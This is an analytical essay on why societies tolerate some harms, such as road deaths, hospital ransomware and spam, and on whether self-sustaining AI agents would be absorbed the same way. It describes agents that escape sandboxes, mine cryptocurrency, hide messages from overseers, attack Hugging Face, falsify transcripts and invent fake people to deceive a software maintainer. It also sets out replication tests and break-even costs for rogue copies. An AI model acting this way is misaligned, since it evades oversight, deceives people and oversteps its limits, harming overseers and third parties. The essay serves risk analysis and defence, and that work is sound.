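Road crashes killed an estimated 36,640 people in the United States in 2025, about 100 a day and 6.7 percent fewer than in 2024, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026). The National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* reports a further drop of 2 percent. Americans still try to make roads safer, but they accept a number of road deaths that they would never accept from hijackers.

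Societies probably tolerate road deaths partly because most people travel by car, so a speed limit low enough to prevent most deaths would slow nearly everybody down every day. The deaths also happen in thousands of separate crashes, few of which make national news.

Starr classed motor vehicles as an involuntary risk, which by his rule people should hardly accept, so it is too simple to say that drivers choose the risk. Participants in Fox-Glassman and Weber's study said cars would have to be about 5 to 8 times safer to be acceptable, whereas commercial flying could be somewhat riskier than it is. But they also wanted skiing to be 7 to 12 times safer, so these answers may be a poor guide to what people would support in practice.

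Zeckhauser and Viscusi argue in *Risk within Reason* that society gives too much weight to rare but striking risks, such as terrorism, and puts too little effort into making cars and diets safer. If they are right, the harms a society refuses to tolerate are not necessarily the ones that do the most damage.

A falling death toll can also hide a danger that has not shrunk. *Risky Business* reports that the number of British children killed on the roads had fallen to about a third of its level in 1922, when there was hardly any traffic. It attributes the drop to parents no longer letting their children out, rather than to safer streets. People who stop answering calls from unknown numbers protect themselves in much the same way.

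### Ransomware and hospital deaths

Ransomware also appears to kill people. *Trends in Ransomware Attacks on US Hospitals* (Neprash, McGlave and colleagues, 2022) reports 374 attacks on American health care providers from 2016 to 2021. Attacks per year rose from 43 to 91, and 44 percent of the 374 disrupted care.

Disrupting hospital care might not cause deaths, because some hospital treatment does patients little good. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) tested whether it does, using the records of Medicare, the public insurance program that mainly covers Americans aged 65 and over. An earlier version of the study, by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, describes the data as 74 attacks that hit 163 hospitals.

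The researchers compared patients who were in a hospital when an attack began with patients who had left it during the previous five weeks. Patients still in the hospital on a given day tend to be sicker, so a higher death rate among them would prove little. The researchers therefore made the same comparison at similar unattacked hospitals elsewhere in the state, and attributed only the difference between the two gaps in death rates to ransomware. This method works if hospitals can't anticipate an attack, and they found that admissions, revenue and death rates in the week before an attack did not predict its timing.

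Among patients already in the hospital, an attack raised the death rate by 1.27 percentage points from a baseline of 3.74 percent. That is a 34 percent increase, or about 13 more deaths per 1,000 patients. When the researchers used hospitals that were attacked later as the comparison group, the increase was 38 percent. The standard error in the first comparison implies a range of roughly 4 to 21 additional deaths per 1,000, so it is much more certain that deaths rose than by how much. Neprash and colleagues found no clear increase at neighboring hospitals that took in diverted patients.

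The earlier version found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some of the patients might have died soon anyway, or the effect may be harder to detect over a longer period. One analysis estimated that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021, according to Reed (2025). That total is small compared with road deaths, though it leaves out everyone with private insurance.

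In October 2023 Neprash told Tradeoffs (2023) that hospitals would probably face major new security requirements within a year, and she hoped the study would help bring them about. In July 2026 she still called ransomware "a major challenge" for hospitals (McDill, 2026, *New study to examine the effects of ransomware attacks*).

The deaths may have had little political effect because nobody can name the victims. If 50 of 1,000 patients die during an attack and 37 would have died anyway, no family can know whether their relative was one of the 13 who died because of it. Cesare Casella's mother, by contrast, knew that her son had been taken, and could sit in chains in a town square to demand his return.

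But visible victims are not enough either. American hijackings made headlines for years before the airlines accepted universal screening, and Italian kidnapping had already fallen steeply before the Casella case. Many fraud victims could tell their stories but keep quiet out of shame.

### Reach, chokepoints and the cost of failure

Whether police can reach offenders matters less than the history of ransomware suggests. Somali piracy collapsed even though the pirates kept part of their refuge, while kidnapping stayed common for a decade in Italy, where the police could reach the kidnappers.

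A chokepoint helps only if someone has a reason to use it, as brand owners did with the banks that handled spammers' payments. A harm can also decline without one, as Somali piracy did.

A more promising explanation is that societies refuse harms that are easy or cheap to prevent. Screening was a small burden on airline passengers, and armed guards were cheap compared with the losses from piracy. Child sexual abuse material is a counterexample, because many companies could afford to check files against NCMEC's list of known images, but few do.

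Filters hid spam but left spammers in business, whereas armed guards helped to end most Somali piracy. These private defences may have had different results because offenders lose different amounts when an attempt fails. A botnet owner loses almost nothing when a message goes unanswered, but a pirate who meets armed guards risks his boat and his life. Ransomware is closer to spam in this respect, since access to a hacked network is now cheap.

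This would explain why good defences suppress some crimes but only contain others. It is only a partial explanation, because kidnapping flourished in Italy for years even though a failed attempt was always dangerous for the kidnapper.

### Which explanation fits which case

Rational tolerance fits card fraud best, because banks bear much of the loss and weigh it against the cost of stricter filters. It partly fits road deaths, because car travel is so useful, but drivers endanger pedestrians and others who do not benefit from the trip. It fits spam poorly, because the costs of spam far exceed the spammers' income.

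Early airline hijackings show that this explanation can rely on bad cost estimates. In 1969 the airlines could argue that searching every passenger would cost more than an occasional detour to Cuba, but they underestimated what passengers would put up with. The companies that would have to pay for prevention often supply the estimates of its cost, and they have a reason to guess high.

Misplaced incentives explain much about robocalls, which earn money for the phone companies that carry them. They also help explain why airlines resisted screening for so long. The evidence from British bank-transfer scams is mixed. The number of cases fell once banks had to reimburse victims, but the amount stolen did not clearly fall.

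Lack of reach best explains why ransomware and much spam persist, since police often can't arrest the people responsible. As this explanation predicts, many ransomware gangs work from Russia and avoid Russian victims. It also predicts that attacks would fall if Russia made serious arrests, but it has arrested too few gang members to test this. Incentives matter too, because ransoms finance further attacks.

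Child sexual abuse material combines both problems, because offenders operate in many countries and platforms don't have to search for it. Italian kidnapping fits none of the three well. The police could reach the kidnappers, the victims' families had strong reasons to want the crime stopped, and the state eventually spent heavily on fighting it.

### Limits of the comparison

Nine cases are too few to test eight factors. Even if every factor were a yes or no, 256 combinations would be possible, and the table contains at most nine, so many different rules would fit the cases equally well.

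The factors also occur together. American hijacking had visible victims, airlines the government could give orders to, and few gates at which to search people, so it is impossible to say which factor mattered most. The cases are well known because of how they turned out, so they leave out harms that were suppressed before they became notorious. These are reasons to be cautious about applying the factors to something new, such as self-sustaining AI agents.

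Whether a harm counts as tolerated or refused depends on when it is assessed. Hijacking would have counted as tolerated in 1971, and so would Somali piracy in 2010. Ransomware may be partway through a similar shift from tolerated to refused, since most victims now refuse to pay and Britain plans to ban some of them from paying.

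## What self-sustaining AI agents would be and what has been seen so far

The people behind spam, ransomware and piracy collect the money and could, in principle, be arrested. A self-sustaining AI agent, which obtains its own money and computing power and keeps itself or its copies running, would have no human operator who collects the money or could be arrested.

An agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running programs, sending messages or making payments. It can copy itself by copying the model's weights, the numbers set during training, onto another computer. It can also copy only its instructions and notes, and pay a company to use the model. The second way is easier, but the company can close the account.

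*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) tested for these abilities, which it called "autonomous replication and adaptation". They included making money through freelance work or cybercrime and spending it on more computing power. An agent could do this without escaping from its developer, because the weights of many models are free to download.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the narrower term "rogue replication" for a population of agents that keeps running after its original task ends, without anyone's authorization. A self-sustaining agent does not have to be rogue in this sense. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes developers who might launch one deliberately and either take a share of what its copies earn or give up both profits and control.

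### Criminals' tools, company agents and ordinary malware

Criminals already use AI. Anthropic (2026) reported in September that it had disrupted hacking operations in which suspected state-sponsored groups, profit-seeking criminals and political activists used its model, Claude. The AI may do much of the work in these operations, but people start them and profit from them. If police arrest those people, the operation will probably end.

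An agent that breaks the rules inside a company's systems can do serious damage, but it is not self-sustaining, because the company supplies the computers, pays for the electricity and can switch them off.

Self-sustaining agents are hardest to distinguish from malware. A worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, needs no operator once someone releases it. But an ordinary worm follows fixed instructions and fails on any device its author did not prepare for. Zhou and Freeman (2026) point out in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that an AI worm could work out how to use an unfamiliar device. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) separates AI worms that people release on purpose from agents that start copying themselves on their own initiative. The distinction matters for deciding who is to blame,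 but the two could be equally hard to remove.

### The break-even condition

An agent that pays its own way has to earn at least as much as it costs to run:

r ≥ c

Here r is the average daily income of one copy, and c is the daily cost of its computing power, including storage and payment fees. For the agent to multiply, r must be greater than c. If a new copy costs s to set up, one copy can pay for it in s / (r − c) days.

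Both costs depend on where the copy runs. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, describes an experiment in which a small Google model ran slowly on 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each, or $825 for the set. The table compares those boxes, assuming five watts per box and electricity at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, with a server rented at an invented price of $2 an hour. The last column shows how much pharmacy spam would cover the running cost if it earned $8 per million messages, slightly more than the Storm botnet's campaign did.

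| Where a copy runs | Set-up cost | Running cost per day | Spam needed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented server | $0 | $48 | 6 million messages |
| 15 purchased TV boxes | $825 | $0.31 | 39,000 messages |
| 15 hijacked TV boxes | $0 | $0 | None |

Spam is a poor way to pay for a server, but a single $50,000 payment on a false invoice would cover the rent for almost three years. The boxes are much cheaper, but they run a weaker model, and the agent would have to get somebody to buy them and plug them in. A copy earning $5 a day on purchased boxes would need about 176 days to pay for a second set.

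An agent that hijacks devices doesn't need income, because the owners pay for the electricity. To survive, it has to infect devices faster than people clean them. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double every few days. If the number doubled every four days, it would grow by 19 percent a day, and defenders would have to clean about one in six infected devices every day to stop the growth.

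Income also limits how many copies can pay for their servers. Storm's pharmacy sales of around $7,000 a day would support at most 145 copies on rented servers, even if the agents kept all the money. More copies running the same scheme would mostly take customers from one another.

### METR's analysis of rogue replication

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, examined whether a population of such agents could grow large. The first copies might come from a publicly released model, stolen weights, or a model that copied itself out of its developer's computers.

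METR considered whether agents could earn money through business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a supplier or manager to trick a company into sending money. It estimated that agents able to compete in that market could earn several hundred million dollars a year. They could spend this on computing hardware and spread themselves over many hidden clusters of computers, so that if the authorities shut one down, the others would keep running. METR found no decisive barrier to any of these steps.

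At $48 a day each, $300 million a year would keep about 17,000 copies running. But the estimate assumes that agents win a share of the market, and human fraudsters can use the same models to compete with them. The agents' one advantage would be that they don't need wages, which were probably the main cost of Storm's pharmacy campaign.

Selection could also make the population harder to remove. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that copies that earn more or evade detection better would gradually replace the others. This requires copies to differ in ways they pass on, and identical copies of a file differ only if they modify themselves or their notes.

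METR nevertheless gave rogue replication lower priority, partly because it expected other dangers, such as AI that speeds up AI research inside a company, to arrive sooner. AI companies also seem to have made replication a lower priority. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes that past versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety policies listed autonomous replication as an ability that required safeguards.

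### What replication tests have found

*RepliBench*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, divides replication into four abilities: obtaining a model's weights, installing them on new computers, acquiring money or computing power, and keeping access to the computers while evading human control. The Institute tested seven leading models on 20 groups of tasks, simulating outside services where possible. In 15 of the 20 groups, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

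The models were good at renting servers and handling cryptocurrency. They did badly at setting up copies that would keep running, and all of them failed an identity check that required a selfie and a matching fake ID. Banks and many other payment firms require similar checks. An agent could avoid them by using cryptocurrency, which anyone with the right key can spend, but it would then need suppliers that accept cryptocurrency and don't ask who is paying.

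RepliBench tests the parts separately, so a model that passes every test might still fail to combine them. Some models also refused tasks or claimed to have finished work they had not started, so the scores may understate what they could do. The Institute warned that performance was rising quickly.

Later tests confirmed this. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, AI agents broke into computers and installed working copies of a model on them. Within 12 months, the success rate for the whole sequence rose from 6 to 81 percent for Anthropic's best models and from 0 to 33 percent for OpenAI's, according to an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. The most capable models would still be hard to hide, because they may need specialized hardware and much more of it.

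Other researchers have built a worm that gets its computing power from its victims. It uses an AI model to break into computers, then runs the model on their graphics chips to plan the next infections. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, attributes the worm to researchers from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the software company ServiceNow. The worm sustained itself in one sense, since each infection supplied computing power for the next, but people built it and ran it on a test network.

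Anthropic's researchers tried something similar with models that anyone can download. They placed a worm on one of eight cloud computers configured to behave like Android devices and told it to spread. GLM-5.2, a fairly large Chinese model, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models completed many of the steps but could not combine them. Zhou and Freeman estimated from past progress that small models would catch up by the end of 2026. Anthropic wants people to secure their devices and to prepare for replicators that are "here to stay", according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026).

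Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, called the experiment "engineered to succeed". The researchers' own software launched the worm, and the target machines required no password. His criticism of the experiment is fair, since it provides little evidence of how often a worm would get into protected devices. But many cheap household devices are badly protected, and the experiment shows that the AI part of the problem is nearly solved.

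### The incidents of 2026

METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power, although they often cheated or deceived people to finish hard tasks.

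The largest known incident came that July. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym, some of which were impossible because of mistakes in their design. The company meant to keep the agents apart, but some, mostly ones with impossible tasks, discovered they could leave messages for one another in a system for installing software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that communicated this way and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked.

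These agents did not sustain themselves, since they ran on computing power that OpenAI paid for. The attack wound down on July 12 after many of their runs ended, and METR could not find out why so many stopped at once. Its investigation left out a later episode in which agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure.

But the agents' projects outlasted individual agents. The agent that started the message board handed its research to a new agent with the same task. The new agent became its designated successor and gave out hundreds of assignments. Agents also falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. A self-sustaining population would need to be able to pass on its work and hide it.

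Later that month, the AI Security Institute had its own incident after it deliberately gave agents internet access and turned off some of their safeguards, according to Cyber Daily's *Oh no, not again* (2026). Willison (2026) quotes the Institute's finding that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. In one case, agents tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people online to press its maintainer to approve the code, Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. The Institute said it had never before seen agents deceive a real person so severely without being asked to, according to Out-Law, a legal news service.

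The attempts failed, and the Institute knew of no harm. These agents weren't self-sustaining either, since the Institute's test supplied their computing power. Still, an agent that can invent several convincing people may be able to get human help with tasks it can't do itself, such as passing an identity check.

Anthropic also disclosed incidents during the same weeks. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that all the events disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and the Institute happened in tests with reduced safeguards or unusually permissive conditions, not in ordinary commercial use. That is somewhat reassuring about commercial products, but Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had not revealed misbehavior this serious.

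The closest known case of an agent obtaining money for itself comes from a December 2025 study by researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. According to Live Science, an experimental agent broke out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Mining turns computing power into money, but a self-sustaining agent would also have to spend that money on more computing power, and there is no report that this agent did.

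By early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed a self-sustaining AI agent outside a test. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026), written in October, said that agents had already broken into other people's systems and out of their own, but that full escape was still hypothetical. The lack of confirmed cases is better evidence against a large population of such agents than against a small one. A few agents that paid their bills would look like ordinary customers to the company renting them servers, and a victim of their fraud would have no reason to suspect that an AI was responsible.

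## Whether self-sustaining AI agents would be absorbed like cybercrime

If a self-sustaining agent paid for its servers through invoice fraud, its victims would report it like any other invoice fraud. Banks, insurers and police already have routines for that crime, so they could absorb the agent's activities without anyone deciding to tolerate rogue AI, or even knowing that an AI was involved.

### The case for absorption

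Early agents would probably be bad at staying in business. *AI #183*, an issue of an AI newsletter, quotes someone who received an email from a sender that claimed to be trying to earn a profit on its own so it could continue to exist. The sender said it was tough to get paid without being human. Another commentator, Colin Percival, replied that other people had received similar emails. People could easily have written these emails as jokes or scams, so the emails are weak evidence that such agents exist. Still, the recipient treated the email as an interesting technical problem, not an emergency.

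Agents would also have little reason to invent new crimes. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 443*, described parts of the internet filling up with agents that talk to one another for purposes such as "mundane crypto scams". Many existing defences work against such scams whether a person or a program runs them. For example, a bank can block a suspicious transfer without knowing who or what set up the receiving account.

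Losses from self-sustaining agents might be too small and scattered to notice. If agents stole $300 million a year, in line with METR's estimate, that would be about 1.4 percent of the losses people reported to the FBI in 2025, and less than 0.1 percent of the roughly $500 billion that Lukosiute and colleagues estimate cybercrime costs worldwide.

Security firms would sell protection against rogue agents, and so would the AI companies whose models make such agents possible. Willison (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote that powerful AI will be needed "to protect against rogue agents in real time" and that OpenAI would make such defences a priority. Pachocki called this the strongest argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly, though he warned against using it as an excuse for recklessness.

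Strict limits on AI would burden many people who have done nothing wrong. One person in ten used ChatGPT regularly by February 2026, according to Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's chief futurist, in *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* also argues that the remedies people use with other technologies suit AI's dangers, including accidents, misuse and misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

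The history of malware offers some reassurance too. The philosopher Maarten Boudry calls computer viruses the closest existing thing to AIs that reproduce in the wild. Attackers and defenders have adapted to each other for decades without "truly catastrophic outcomes", as Boudry writes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*

### Achiam's forecast

Achiam expects many rogue AIs but doubts they will be catastrophic. He worked on AI safety at OpenAI, then became its chief futurist, and left the company in the summer of 2026. *Rogue AI Agents wreak havoc as concern grows at OpenAI* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World) quotes his view at length.

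He would not be very surprised if a few rogue AIs already existed, though they would probably be incompetent and would not last long without substantial human help. He expects there to be many within a few years. He wants researchers to work out how many there are, what resources they might command, and how to detect and manage them. He thinks even starting this work requires admitting that a strategy of pure containment or alignment (making AIs that reliably want what people want) is "wishful thinking". He guesses that the result will be nowhere near as catastrophic as people predict, because loss of control is "a matter of degree". He asks what coercive power rogue AIs will actually have.

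Achiam uses "containment" to mean keeping AIs from getting loose at all. His own proposal is closer to how email providers contain spam, because it would limit the damage without stopping the source.

The blog that quotes Achiam answers his question about coercive power by arguing that rogue agents could take over the software that runs banks, power grids, hospitals and air traffic control. A very capable agent might do that, but Achiam's forecast depends on how capable rogue agents will be. Still, ransomware gangs already disrupt hospitals, apparently with fatal results, and an agent would need only a gang's abilities to do the same, so an outcome far less severe than people fear could still include many deaths.

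Achiam gives no figures to support his guess, and he has been optimistic before. *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis* quotes him earlier dismissing anyone who put the chance of advanced AI immediately and intentionally killing everyone at 5 to 10 percent or more. In his farewell message to OpenAI, he told colleagues that risk is inseparable from progress and that they should actively manage that risk.

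### How companies get used to unsafe agents

Companies can also become too relaxed about agents they run themselves. In Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Johann Rehberger borrows the term "normalization of deviance" from Diane Vaughan's account of the Challenger disaster to describe a gradual over-reliance on the output of language models, especially in agents. These models are unreliable, so systems that include them need security controls that work even when the model misbehaves. Rehberger fears that the industry is quietly treating warning signs as normal.

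Willison (2025) applies the idea to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as a web page. He wonders whether anyone will care before such an attack causes real economic harm and makes headlines.

A company can run an agent for a year without a serious failure and wrongly conclude that its precautions are good enough. Suppose 1,000 companies each run an agent that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious failure on any given day. About 694 of them will have no failure in a year, although they face the same risk as the other 306.

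*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity?* criticizes people who seem content if AIs lie or cheat only about 1 percent of the time. At that rate, an AI that performs a million tasks a day would misbehave 10,000 times a day.

Rehberger is concerned with agents that have an owner, but habits like these could also help a self-sustaining agent get started. A company that routinely gives agents passwords and payment cards may be slow to notice when an agent uses them to rent a server for itself.

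### The case against absorption

Boudry's comparison with viruses depends on defenders keeping up. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, whose paper he discusses, are less confident that they will. They argue that any imperfect attempt to control an evolving population favors the members best at evading control, just as widespread use of antibiotics favors resistant bacteria. Spam also changed to get past filters, but people had to make the changes.

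Boudry accepts much of this. He thinks AIs will probably reproduce in the wild at some point, through accident or malice, and that getting rid of all of them would then be very hard. But he expects a long arms race that people could survive, since parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. His exception is an AI that improves itself too fast for anyone to respond, which he considers very implausible. He still thinks self-replicating agents should probably be banned.

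Computing power and model access are possible chokepoints. A hosting company can close an agent's account, and an AI company can stop serving it. In the summer of 2026, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to be able to shut down a model or cut off customers in a crisis. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, supports the bill but points out some gaps. The maximum fine is around $20 million a day, which a large company could afford. Coverage also depends on a model's past revenue, so the bill would not cover a new model. Nobody can switch off every copy of a model once people have downloaded it.

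Hosting companies may not want to look closely at customers who pay. In *AI 2027 – Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional account of the near future, a provider realizes an AI is renting its machines. Reporting the AI would probably lead to confiscation without compensation, so somebody at the provider copies it and sells the copy. In reality, small phone companies already have a similar reason to keep carrying robocalls.

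A developer is also easier to find than a spammer. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. If such suits succeed, they will shift losses to a company that could have prevented them. British banks had a similar incentive to prevent scams once they had to refund victims, though losses in Britain did not clearly fall.

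Liability would be less useful against an agent that somebody built from a downloaded model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Polluting the Agentic Commons* (2023) describes a hypothetical man who releases a self-copying bot to torment his former partner. He later regrets it, but thousands of computers are running copies and he can't stop them. The former partner could sue him, but winning would not stop the bot.

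### Reactions to the incidents of 2026

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did not sustain themselves, but the response shows how people react when AI agents break into real systems. That response at first looked like a refusal to live with such attacks. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. OpenAI also let outside investigators work on its premises for six days, and they analyzed about 1,300 transcripts there, as MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) describes.

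The incidents changed what some journalists thought worth covering. In May, a New York Times writer met Nate Soares, who warns that AI could end humanity, but other issues seemed more pressing at the time. After the attack, the writer took up the subject in *When AI goes rogue* (The Star, 2026).

Insiders' warnings grew more alarming that autumn. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) lists several from September. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI could take over the entire internet in six to 12 months. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that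 in November Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, gave odds of "maybe 20 percent" that misaligned AI would prevent people from living normally within a year.

But others played down the danger. Wilkins called Christiano's appearance "bizarre", and Franzen was more worried about people using AI to hurt one another. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* objected that OpenAI had switched off the models' safety mechanisms to see how well they could hack. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who used it for failures that are almost inevitable in complex systems. The term does not imply that anyone should accept such failures.

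Some politicians did not treat the attack as urgent either. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met lawmakers soon afterwards, reporters asked him whether Hugging Face had come up. "Not really," he said, according to notes that Mowshowitz quotes.

It later emerged that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website that spring and used it as a bulletin board. OpenAI officials had known for weeks but kept quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack, according to a CNBC report quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

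The reactions are better evidence that people would refuse to live with a dramatic threat than with a petty one. Most of the fear is about AI taking over, and people could fear that while still putting up with agents that commit petty theft, which are the ones most likely to be absorbed. In the summer's incidents, the public could also blame a well-known company, which might not be possible with an agent built from a downloaded model.

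### When tolerance hides growth

Absorption may be both likely and dangerous. In the *Rogue Replication Timeline* scenario, people release copies of a capable model in mid-2026, mostly to earn money. Governments cannot remove them all without shutting down most data centers, so they target the most harmful first. The public panics briefly, and experts reassure it. There are about 100,000 rogue AIs by November 2026 and a million by early 2027.

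Those dates seem to be wrong, since no case has yet been confirmed outside a test, but the process is still plausible. If authorities remove the most destructive agents first, damage can fall while the number of agents grows, and officials may take the lower damage as a sign of success.

Suppose that a population of agents doubles every month, and that defenders then remove a fixed share of it. Each month the population is multiplied by

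2 × (1 − share removed)

A population of agents that would otherwise double each month is stable only if defenders remove half of the agents each month. If they remove 40 percent, the population grows by 20 percent a month (2 × 0.6 = 1.2) and about ninefold in a year (1.2¹² ≈ 8.9).

| Share removed each month | Monthly change | Agents after a year, starting from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | +40% | 56,700 |
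| 40% | +20% | 8,900 |
| 50% | 0% | 1,000 |
| 60% | −20% | 69 |

Defenders could truthfully report record takedowns every month while losing, so counting takedowns would not reveal the problem. At a 40 percent removal rate, they remove 800 agents in the first month and about 5,900 in the twelfth because the number of agents keeps growing.

It is even easier to be misled when some agents are better hidden than others. Suppose that defenders remove 60 percent of ordinary agents each month but only 30 percent of a better-hidden kind, which makes up 100 of the first 1,000. The total falls to about 735 after three months, and the problem seems to be going away. But the better-hidden agents keep multiplying, so the total passes 1,000 again in the seventh month and reaches about 5,700 by the end of the year, nearly all of them the better-hidden kind. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn about this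 effect.

### Whether limited income would cap the population

No population can double forever. Spammers can send more messages at almost no cost, but few people buy what they advertise, as the Storm botnet's pharmacy campaign showed. Sending twice as many messages to the same people probably won't double sales, so new spammers mostly compete for existing customers.

Agents that rent servers at $48 a day would face a similar limit. If 1,000 agents grew by 20 percent a month, they would reach 17,000 in about 16 months, roughly the most that $300 million a year could support. A million copies would need $17.5 billion a year, more than four-fifths of all the losses people reported to the FBI in 2025. Fraud alone is unlikely to support the population in the *Rogue Replication Timeline* at that price.

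But the limit could rise. If the cost of running a copy fell by 90 percent, the same income would support ten times as many copies. Agents could also do lawful work, which is a far larger market than fraud. Agents on hijacked devices would pay no rent, so the limit would not apply to them.

Limited criminal income would therefore probably restrain an early population of agents that lived on fraud and paid rent, but relying on this for long would be risky because, once the income ran short, the survivors would be the agents that found new sources of money.

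### Applying the eight factors

The factors from the comparison of nine harms mostly suggest that people would absorb agents that supported themselves through small frauds. These entries are also judgements, about a harm that nobody has yet observed.

| Factor | Agents that live on small frauds | Favors |
|---|---|---|
| Visible victims | Few, as victims may not know an AI was involved | Absorption |
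| Deaths | Few | Absorption, weakly |
| Organized losers | Banks, for some losses | Unclear |
| Usable chokepoint | Server rental and paid access to models, but not hijacked devices | Refusal, partly |
| Party to hold liable | The developer or whoever launched the agent, if known | Refusal, partly |
| Offenders within reach | Often nobody to arrest | Absorption |
| Cost of prevention | Moderate for identity checks, high for limits on downloadable models | Absorption |
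| Private containment | Good against familiar scams | Absorption |

Several entries would change if an agent shut down a power grid. The victims would be visible, and utilities and governments would have strong reasons to act together. Two violent hijackings in late 1972 ended the airlines' resistance to screening within months. But deaths alone might not force a similar change, because ransomware attacks on hospitals have apparently killed patients without doing so.

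Having no offender to arrest is a bigger problem than having one in a safe haven. In Becker's model, deterrence depends on the chance and severity of punishment, and neither has an obvious meaning for a program with no owner. Penalties could still deter the people who launch agents, host them or launder their money, but some governments might not want to impose them. In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, some countries welcome the agents' extra labor.

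Like a spammer, an agent would also lose little when an attempt fails. An agent whose fraud fails can try another victim, and if a hosting company closes one account, other copies keep running. Good private defences would therefore probably contain agents without suppressing them.

### Signs to watch for

If societies were absorbing self-sustaining agents, several changes should be visible:

- Laws would set conditions for running an agent without a human operator, such as registration, instead of forbidding it.
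- Insurers would include losses from rogue agents in ordinary policies at a routine price. If they excluded such losses, that would suggest they still found the risk too uncertain or too large.
- Hosting companies would budget for stolen computing power every year, as banks do for card fraud.
- Companies would stop announcing incidents. OpenAI's silence about the German website is a possible early example, but a company may also keep quiet because it fears outrage or a lawsuit, which would mean the harm is not yet normal.
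- News coverage would fade while incidents continued.
- Officials would report how many agents they had removed without estimating how many were left.

Signs that societies were refusing to live with self-sustaining AI agents would include identity checks for anyone who rents powerful servers, courts that make developers pay for the damage agents cause, and falling estimates of how many agents are still running.

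That estimate would be hard to make, but ecologists have a method for counting animals they can't see all at once. Suppose one security company finds 200 agents, another independently finds 150, and 30 appear on both lists. The second company has found 30 of the first company's 200, or 15 percent. If it has also found 15 percent of the whole population, there are about 150 / 0.15 = 1,000 agents. The true number would be higher if some agents were good at hiding from both companies.
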